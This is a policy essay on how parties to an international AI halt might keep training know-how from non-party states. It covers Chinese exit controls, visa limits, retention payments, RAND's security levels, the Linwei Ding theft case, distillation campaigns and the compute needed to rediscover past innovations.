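Confidentiality agreements forbid former employees to disclose a company's secrets but leave them free to use their general skill. The distinction is hard to enforce, because a researcher who advises new colleagues against trying an idea may be revealing the result of an expensive failed experiment, and no outsider could tell. Non-compete agreements avoid this problem by keeping people from working for a rival, but California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce them. Britain does if the terms are reasonable, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind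 had paid some British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. China allows such agreements for up to two years. A court in a non-party would have little reason to enforce either kind of contract for a foreign company.

A waiting period might gain the parties nothing even if everyone obeyed it, and the same is true of a short court order against publishing. Suppose a non-party is four years from a capability, and a researcher brings it methods worth a year of progress. The non-party would then reach the capability at the end of the third year, whether the researcher arrived on the first day or at the end of that year, so a one-year non-compete would cause no delay. In practice the researcher would have to arrive somewhat before the end of the third year, since tacit skill takes time to pass on.

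### China's exit controls

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. It began to treat private AI staff similarly around the time of the dispute over Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta set out to buy Manus for $2 billion in December 2025 (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). The commerce ministry reviewed the deal in January, and in March the press reported that China had barred the company's chief executive from leaving (*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, a 2026 briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls). In April, China's planning agency decided to stop the sale on national security grounds (Sing Tao Daily, 2026, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*), and Meta then had to undo the purchase. Beijing could still act against the company after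 its move to Singapore, partly because the founders were in China when officials decided to keep them there.

On 26 May Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries the full report. Those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Officials select them more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need permission. All of this comes from unnamed people, who did not say which agencies give approval or how many staff need it. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Prior also cites a report by the technology news site The Information that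 some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports.

China's published rules on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving who has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Immigration officers carry out the decision. The article sets no limit on the length of a ban in technology cases, although bans for people who have obtained travel documents by fraud or committed certain crimes abroad must last between six months and three years. Article 6 requires the authority to give written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

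Lawyers disagree about when officials can use the new power. CISTEC thinks it gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a particular export rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say officials need an actual violation and may not stop people merely because of their job or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan. Since China's export catalogue does not obviously cover general training methods, a researcher who took one abroad might not have broken any rule. But Song and Guan also point to an older law that lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. The approval scheme that Bloomberg described is not in the new rules, so it presumably rests on that law or on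 informal pressure.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun to extend the scheme to families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, the spouses and children of some executives in AI and semiconductors now need approval even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources, again unnamed, said that Beijing planned to add more people over time, but the measures did not amount to a complete ban, and it was unclear whether they applied to every restricted employee's family. An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company, however, told Sing Tao Daily that the families of its staff with access to secrets could still travel and their children could still apply to study abroad, although the staff themselves had faced exit limits for several years, even for trips to Hong Kong.

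### The right to leave

Exit controls conflict with the human right to leave any country, including one's own, under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. Governments may restrict the right to leave by law where national security requires it, but in 1999 the UN committee that interprets the covenant stated that governments may not stop people from leaving merely for holding state secrets.

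The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had for years refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket design bureau. The court found that this violated his right to leave the country, partly because he could have passed on what he knew without travelling. An AI researcher could also share knowledge by telephone, although explaining how to run a large training project would take many conversations.

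An agreement that respected this right could allow exit bans only in individual cases, for a limited time and with an appeal to a court. Selecting people by their importance to the country, as China reportedly does, would be hard to justify under those conditions. The time limit is also a problem because short bans may achieve little. In the example above, a ban would have to last more than three years before it delayed the non-party at all, and the longer it lasted, the harder it would be to defend as necessary. A halt would worsen this problem because the secrets would stay useful for longer.

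### Refusing entry

No government has to admit foreign researchers, so visa limits raise fewer legal problems. They also take effect before people have learned anything useful to take home. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes help China's military acquire civilian technology. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visa applications, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The charge was meant to protect American workers' jobs, but it also affects AI laboratories. Once admitted, foreign staff may still need deemed-export licences for particular technologies.

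American developers would struggle without Chinese researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that analysts such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that the benefits of employing them far outweigh the risk of espionage. That judgement assumes that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI. Parties that had agreed to stop advancing would lose less by turning researchers away, and would care more about the know-how those researchers might take home.

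#### Thirty to one

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of an October *New York Times* article, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. This ratio sounds like a count of people who moved that year, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as comparing moves in the two directions.

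The 30 to 1 ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced the education and workplaces of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 researchers with papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The ratio compares the number of researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States with the number of American origin working in China, where origin means the country of a researcher's first degree. It measures the size of the two groups at one moment, after they had built up over many years. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

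The ratio leaves out the people who matter most for the spread of know-how. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing, spent ten years at an American laboratory and then went home would count as a Chinese researcher in China and would not affect the ratio. It also covers only NeurIPS authors, who publish their work, whereas the most valuable secrets belong to companies that have largely stopped publishing.

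*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions and had papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were elsewhere. Of the ten, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download. The number of researchers who leave is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how leaves with them, and a policy that kept 90% of researchers in the country could still fail.

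### Whether barriers backfire

Critics argue that barriers drive away the people they are supposed to keep, or help other countries build their own centres of research. Bloomberg warned in its May report that travel limits might force ambitious Chinese engineers to choose between staying at home and going abroad early in their careers. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by Prior, expects limits on skilled workers to harm China more than its limits on moving money. These are predictions, since the controls are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

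The predicted effect is plausible, because a restriction that applies only to important people gives everyone else a reason to leave before they become important. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to people who had worked with secrets, and some people who hoped to emigrate avoided such jobs. Engineers who leave early take little know-how with them, so exit controls could still protect existing methods, but the country would lose some of the people who would have invented new ones. That loss would be serious for a government trying to win a race, but much less so for parties that had agreed to halt.

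There is more evidence about entry barriers. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals could not get enough H-1B visas, they hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Carnegie found that the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. It attributes the rise to both American visa restrictions and the growth of China's AI industry, without separating their effects. But the share of US-based NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees also rose, by four percentage points. IANS notes that many of them probably chose to come before the latest restrictions, so a decline might not show yet.

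Chinese laboratories may also no longer need much foreign training. According to a Hoover Institution and Stanford study summarised in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), visa curbs and export controls alone cannot close America's talent gap with China, because China now produces researchers for frontier models who have never studied, worked or published abroad. If so, refusing entry to Chinese researchers would withhold less know-how than it would have ten years ago. Refusing entry could still matter for non-parties with weaker universities.

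The best-known case of exit and entry policy backfiring is that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. When he tried to go home, they kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme. The specific secrets he knew may well have been out of date by then, but he still knew how to organise a large research programme and train others to work in it.

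This argument depends a good deal on which countries join the agreement. According to Carnegie, 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. If both countries joined, researchers trying to escape their controls would have to move somewhere with far fewer colleagues and probably far fewer chips. If China stayed outside, researchers who left American laboratories could find a large industry there ready to use their knowledge.

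### Paying people to stay

The parties could also make leaving less attractive, an approach that has been tried on a large scale once, after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2001), an American government audit, between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists had worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Soviet Union. Their salaries collapsed after the breakup, and Western governments feared that some would work for states such as Iran or North Korea. In late 1992, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped dozens of missile specialists on their way to North Korea.

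The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed that year to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which started funding projects in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research, and the centre paid successful applicants directly and free of tax, so that their institutes and the state could not take a share. Many did this work part time and kept their old jobs. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. GAO reported that the United States had appropriated $227 million for the two centres by May 2001. That is at most a few thousand dollars for each scientist who had worked on the Soviet programmes.

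The best evidence that the money helped is *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, for which Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing, whereas Russian grants made no such difference. What scientists say they would consider is not the same as what they would do, however. Those who won Western grants may also have already differed from the rest, for instance by having better contacts in the West.

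Nobody knows how many former bioweapons scientists went to countries of concern. A Pentagon official quoted in *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said about 300 had emigrated but could not say how many had gone to those countries. One former laboratory director wrote in his memoirs that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. Without a reliable count of departures, an evaluator cannot tell whether the centre stopped many scientists from leaving or whether few wanted to leave.

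Auditors also found that such programmes could help sustain the weapons institutes they were meant to wind down. In 2007 GAO examined a parallel programme run by the US Department of Energy. More than half of the scientists in the projects it analysed claimed no weapons experience, and officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes said that the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. GAO recommended that the department reassess whether the programme was still needed. The Moscow centre also depended on Russia's consent, and it moved to Kazakhstan in 2015 after Russia withdrew.

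#### Paying AI researchers

A halt in AI research would leave many specialists in a position somewhat like that of the Soviet scientists, with valuable skills and no permitted way to use them fully. Employing them would cost much more than employing the Soviet scientists did. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about 22 times what the United States had appropriated for the two science centres by 2001. Governments whose companies build data centres costing tens of billions could still afford this, and many researchers would stay for less because they have families and homes in party states.

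Money might not be enough to keep the most ambitious researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that Chinese researchers abroad now have more reason to return because they can do frontier work at home. Under a halt, non-parties could offer such work, but the parties could not do so without breaking their own agreement. The parties could fund research on AI safety, medicine or other uses of existing models, but some of it would involve training experiments that might reveal more efficient methods. The American auditors' experience suggests that the parties would also have to pay only people who already had sensitive know-how, or they would end up training new specialists.

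The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* recommends retaining researchers through funding and a sense of civic purpose rather than coercive controls like China's. That is probably right for most researchers, since it keeps them without violating anyone's rights. For the few who know a complete recipe for training a frontier model, the parties might also want a short exit ban, to give themselves time to make a better offer before the researcher leaves.

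None of these measures would help if a non-party could acquire the know-how without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the Soviet brain drain had increasingly taken the form of institutes at home training foreign specialists. In July 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The AI equivalent would be a consultant who advises a foreign laboratory by video call in the evenings. Border officials would have no chance to detect this, so an employer would have to.

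## Secrecy inside AI laboratories, and how it fails

Leading AI companies already guard their methods for commercial reasons, but critics say they do it badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner expects military dominance to depend on AI as capable as human experts. He wants American laboratories to protect their weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, and he considers protecting the secrets more urgent. He argues that a stolen copy of a 2024 model would soon lose most of its value, but that developers were already inventing the methods that would produce far more powerful models.

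He assumed that efficiency improves about 3.2× a year, and thought American companies could build up an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power if they kept their secrets. By the lag formula, that would delay a state outside the agreement with a constant stock of chips by two to four years. He guessed that export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, which at the same rate equals a delay of only about a year.

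According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and some talked about them at parties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. Aschenbrenner still thought companies could protect their secrets, because only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and the company could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He accepted that security would slow research, but thought it better for America to build its lead at 90% of full speed than to have rivals steal all of it.

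Both of Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism have weaknesses. In April 2024 Jane Street itself sued a competitor and two former traders, alleging that they had taken a strategy that earned about $1 billion in 2023. The parties settled that December. Aschenbrenner also concedes that more people need to know the basic idea of a breakthrough than its details, and for something like the Chinchilla rebalancing, the basic idea is most of the secret.

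Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. He also expected them to pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. Two years later, the best open-weight models trailed them by only about four months. Leaks would explain this small gap, but so would outsiders finding similar methods themselves or training on the leading models' outputs.

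### RAND's five levels

For protection against states, Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended that study from model weights to methods. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The experts judged which routes of theft were feasible for which kinds of adversary, and how well particular defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find defences that were too weak or needlessly strong, and adjusted their proposals.

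The result is five security levels, each meant to stop one class of adversary. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary | Resources for one operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions such as secure logins, encryption and monitoring |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good practice across the whole organisation, staff training, exit procedures, informal limits on who sees sensitive research |
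| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Formal secrecy labels and compartments, staff screening and monitoring, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel |
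| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-grade vetting, work only at approved sites, no staff shared between the most secret compartments |

RAND does not recommend a particular level. A company has to decide how valuable a method is and who is likely to try to steal it, and can then look up roughly what protection would take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet the first two levels, and they compare the third with what defence contractors do. They say level 4 is "likely" to stop most routine state operations, but only that one could plausibly claim level 5 would stop most of the highest-priority ones.

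The levels are based on expert opinion, because nobody has tested them against a real intelligence service. Most of the experts specialised in some form of security, and only one listed AI research as a field of expertise. The panel was therefore probably better at judging how secrets escape than how much work a research team could still do at level 4 or 5.

### Why compartments come first

Compartmentalisation means giving each person or system only the part of a secret that the work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their framework because methods are much more scattered than weights. A company can keep a weights file on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need their training methods every day. The company therefore has to reduce how many places a method is written down and how many people know all of it.

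The compartments become stricter with each level. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with colleagues who don't need it. At level 3, each compartment has a name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Level 4 adds technical barriers, so that even a system administrator in one compartment can't read another's files. A spy who got a job at the laboratory would then learn about only one area of research. At level 5, the most secret compartments also have separate staff and suppliers.

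However, compartmentalizing a simple idea does not make it any harder for the people who work on it to pass it on, because each of them knows all of it. Compartments work better for a long training recipe, where one team can prepare the data and another can design the network without either learning the whole recipe. Even then, somebody has to put the pieces together, and RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

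AI tools make compartmentalization harder. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may show one team's methods to another, and security staff at frontier developers told the researchers that they are increasingly worried about this. A company that uses AI for much of its research would need to compartmentalize both its staff and its AI systems.

### People as the weakest point

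The study lists 44 ways methods could leak, 38 of them taken from the earlier study of weights. It adds the other six mainly because people can talk about a method. The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of adversary, including an amateur with $1,000. These channels usually depend on a mistake by the laboratory, so the adversary needs little skill. For example, a researcher may say too much in a conference talk, or a former employee may keep information that the laboratory never asked them to return.

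Workshop participants repeatedly named human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. Research culture adds to the threat because scientists are used to explaining their work to anyone who takes an intelligent interest. Many also work from home, in shared offices or while travelling, where their employer has little control over who sees or hears them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone cannot solve the problem.

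This limits what parties to an agreement could achieve with money and software. They could pay for better computer security at every laboratory within a year or two, but they would also need thousands of researchers to change how they talk to friends and colleagues. The first two levels would still be worth having, because they cost little and would stop the weakest adversaries from getting methods through carelessness.

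### Why the top levels need a government

A non-party's intelligence service belongs in the fourth or fifth class, and few companies could defend themselves against it without help. The strictest facilities need specialised construction and official accreditation, which can take years. Companies would also need a government, or something close to one, to vet staff to government standards. Aschenbrenner adds that only a state can threaten people with prison for leaking. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal an advanced model's weights even after a crash security programme by the company, if China made the theft its first priority.

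Employment law is another obstacle. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) notes that state laws may discourage AI companies from vetting and monitoring their staff intensively, and asks Congress to consider removing such barriers. Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She wants companies to identify the few people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets, and warns against broad measures that would drive away foreign researchers.

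Most AI researchers would find work at a level 4 laboratory unfamiliar. They would have to report certain personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They could work remotely only from fixed, approved places. They would also have to take holidays at set intervals, so that a colleague covering for them might notice anything irregular. Level 5 would forbid remote work on protected methods and might require people to live on site.

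RAND's experts disagreed about whether shielded and soundproofed buildings would be worthwhile. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against a state, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that the benefit justified the cost. Both sides accepted that the strictest measures would slow research. That slowdown matters less under a halt, because a laboratory that no longer developed new methods could lock the old ones away and let almost nobody use them, although its former researchers would still remember them.

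Several parties to a multinational agreement may hold the same method. If one laboratory protects it at security level 5 and another at level 2, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal it from the second. The parties would therefore need a common minimum security standard.

### Known breaches

Only a few thefts from AI developers are publicly known. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. The public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

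In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner says much of the stolen data can probably be used to train advanced models. If better data accounts for much of the measured progress in efficiency, a supplier like Mercor holds some of the most useful know-how even though it doesn't train frontier models itself. An agreement that set security standards only for laboratories would leave such suppliers unprotected.

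### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI developer is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors proved at trial that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. The files described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

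On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese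 entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding's files covered infrastructure more than training methods. They could have helped a non-party get more useful computation from its chips, but they would not have reduced the computation that a model needs. They might also have been hard to use elsewhere. The Wire China reports that a recruiter had passed on one Chinese company's doubts about whether Google engineers could adapt to other firms, since Google builds most of its infrastructure itself. At the trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

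Google's security staff first noticed the theft in early December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, when they found that Ding had copied 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Google reopened the case only after a tip on 29 December. A month before the tip, Ding had presented his start-up to investors on stage in Beijing, with a slide about his work on Google's computing platform.

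Ding copied thousands of pages, and Google's logs recorded the uploads. Someone who memorised a training method would leave no such record and might never be caught. Ding told his Chinese business partner that confidentiality rules covered Google's documents but not what an employee knew after leaving the company. Less than a year in prison is also a weak deterrent if some secrets really are worth $100 million.

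### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities by paying for access and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Toner notes that companies routinely distil their own models and that academics use the technique for research. American developers object when a competitor distils their models in breach of their terms of service.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published evidence of distillation campaigns or sent it to Congress. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises this evidence. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek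 concentrated on reasoning, and used Claude in part to grade answers while training its own model. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He said the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with AI companies and help them develop defences. He also argued that developers who build on distillation should have little confidence that their models are reliable.

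Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of data for pretraining. If each were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could matter much more in the training that follows pretraining. In January 2025 DeepSeek gave several small open models strong reasoning skills by training them on about 800,000 examples produced by its own R1 model. The 16 million exchanges are 20 times as many, although many of them may have been of little use.

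The figures come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much the campaigns helped. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against all three Chinese companies, accepts that the gain is hard to measure and probably varies with the skill being copied.

Compartments inside a laboratory don't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the outputs that the company sells. Distillation doesn't reveal how the company trained the model, but a non-party that can copy an ability has less need to know the method. Anthropic has tried to detect suspicious patterns of use, check customers more carefully and make its models' answers less useful for training. Toner warns that stricter controls would also block some legitimate customers. Parties to an agreement could go further and sell their most capable models only to vetted customers,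 but this would reduce the models' commercial value and would not affect models that anyone can already download.

### How much theft explains

Some American officials and commentators treat theft as the main reason Chinese developers have kept close to American ones. Toner, who testified the day before the White House memo, is more cautious. She finds strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation and thinks it clearly helps them, but she considers several other factors, some legitimate and some not, at least as important. Distillation can speed up or replace certain steps in training a model, mainly producing the training data, but the developer must still do the rest.

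Toner also stresses that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal. Her view fits DeepSeek's published work, which describes methods in enough detail for American companies to learn from them. If Toner is right, perfect security at American laboratories would slow China down much less than it would if China depended on stealing their know-how.

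Toner doesn't quantify any of these factors. She recommends that American intelligence agencies find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the Chinese government helps them.

### How long a secret might hold

The number of people who know a secret matters a great deal to how long it lasts. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a hostile state learn it, whether on purpose or by accident. If *n* people know the secret, the chance that it is still safe after *t* years is

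0.999^(*nt*)

Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year. If 1,000 people know it, it will more likely than not have leaked after about eight months. If 30 people know it, that takes about 23 years. The 0.1% is invented, but the comparison explains why both Aschenbrenner and RAND want fewer people to have access.

Limiting the secret to 30 people would be hard. If five companies each had 30 people who knew it, the 23 years would shrink to less than five. Staff turnover has a similar effect, because people who leave still remember the secret. If a single team of 30 replaced six members a year, the odds of a leak would be even after 11 years. A state that put serious effort into obtaining one method would also raise the risk that each person leaks it. If that risk were 1% a year, even a stable team of 30 would probably lose the secret in a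 little over two years.

Whether two years of secrecy is long enough depends on how far behind the non-party is. Like a short exit ban, it might gain the parties nothing against a non-party four years from a capability, but five years would be enough. The parties could therefore hold off a non-party that is close more easily than one that is many years away. Under a halt lasting decades, they should expect to lose most of the simple methods they began with.

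The atomic bomb project shows that a state can quickly get through strong security. The US Army guarded the laboratory at Los Alamos and compartmentalised most of the wider project, though scientists inside the laboratory could discuss one another's work. In June 1945, before the first test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. Even with the stolen design, it still had to build the reactors and produce the plutonium.

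Public evidence can't show how often AI theft succeeds. Ding promoted his business openly, and distillation passes through the victim's own servers, so both are much easier to notice than a short conversation about a training method. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes that China downloads all American AI research every night. No public evidence confirms this, but the small number of known cases doesn't refute it.

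A non-party's progress is not a reliable sign of theft, because its own scientists might have made the same discovery. The parties might have to spy on the non-party to find out which happened. The United States identified Klaus Fuchs in 1949 by decrypting Soviet cables, four years after he had given the Soviet Union the design of an atomic bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, also passed it secrets, and the public did not learn of this until the 1990s.

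## Whether outsiders would find the same methods themselves

A non-party's scientists may find a method themselves even if nobody leaks it. As with delayed publication, secrecy then lengthens the non-party's lag only by the time its scientists take to find each method, multiplied by the share of progress withheld. If the parties withhold half of their progress and the scientists take four months to find each method, secrecy adds two months to the lag.

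Outsiders have found secret methods themselves in at least two cases in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found the encryption method now called RSA, and three researchers at MIT found it independently four years later. In 1974 a team at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it 16 years later, in 1990. A comparable secret about AI training would probably not last as long, because few people outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s, whereas more than 25,000 researchers published at NeurIPS in 2025.

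### People, chips and a hint

To rediscover a method, a state needs both people who can recognise a promising idea and chips to test it on. Knowing that the method is possible also helps a great deal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. Counting only the technical staff of frontier companies would give a few thousand, and counting every software engineer would give tens of millions. The chance of rediscovery also depends on how many laboratories these people are spread across. A laboratory with a 10% chance each year of finding a particular method would need about six and a half years to reach a 50% chance, but 20 such laboratories working independently would need only four months. Real laboratories are not fully independent because they read the same papers and pursue the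 same ideas, and the others benefit from a discovery only if the laboratory that makes it shares it. Still, the calculation suggests that China's many developers make it harder to keep secrets from the country. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

A rival's test score can be enough of a hint. Parties that continued their research in secret but sold the resulting models would give outsiders one with every release, whereas parties that halted their research would give very few.

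### What past innovations took to develop

Finding these methods takes fewer chips than one might expect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. The catalogue includes only techniques that the developers had used or had cited as an inspiration.

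For each innovation, Barnett added up the arithmetic needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. Some researchers gave him figures directly. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of arithmetic. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which could be checked without training a whole model.

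The table below uses the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft to convert some of his figures into time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 | 42 minutes |
| FlashAttention (computes attention with less memory traffic) | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 2022 | 1.05×10^23 | 77 days |
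| Multi-head latent attention (stores less data for each word) | 2024 | 1.56×10^23 | 114 days |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 3.85×10^23 | 281 days |

Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10^21 FLOP. Barnett had hardware figures for only 23, and 14 of those took no more than the equivalent of about eight H100s. He concludes that even a cap at eight H100s, or at the computation used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He also infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival states' progress on methods. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

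The half of the innovations that fit under the arithmetic limit only partly overlaps with the half that fit under the hardware limit. Several techniques for spreading training across many chips used very little arithmetic but a lot of hardware, and one from 2021 used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. By the figures in Barnett's table, only about a third of the innovations fit under both limits. Missing the techniques that need more hardware is less of a handicap for a small non-party, because a state with eight chips has little use for a way of coordinating 480.

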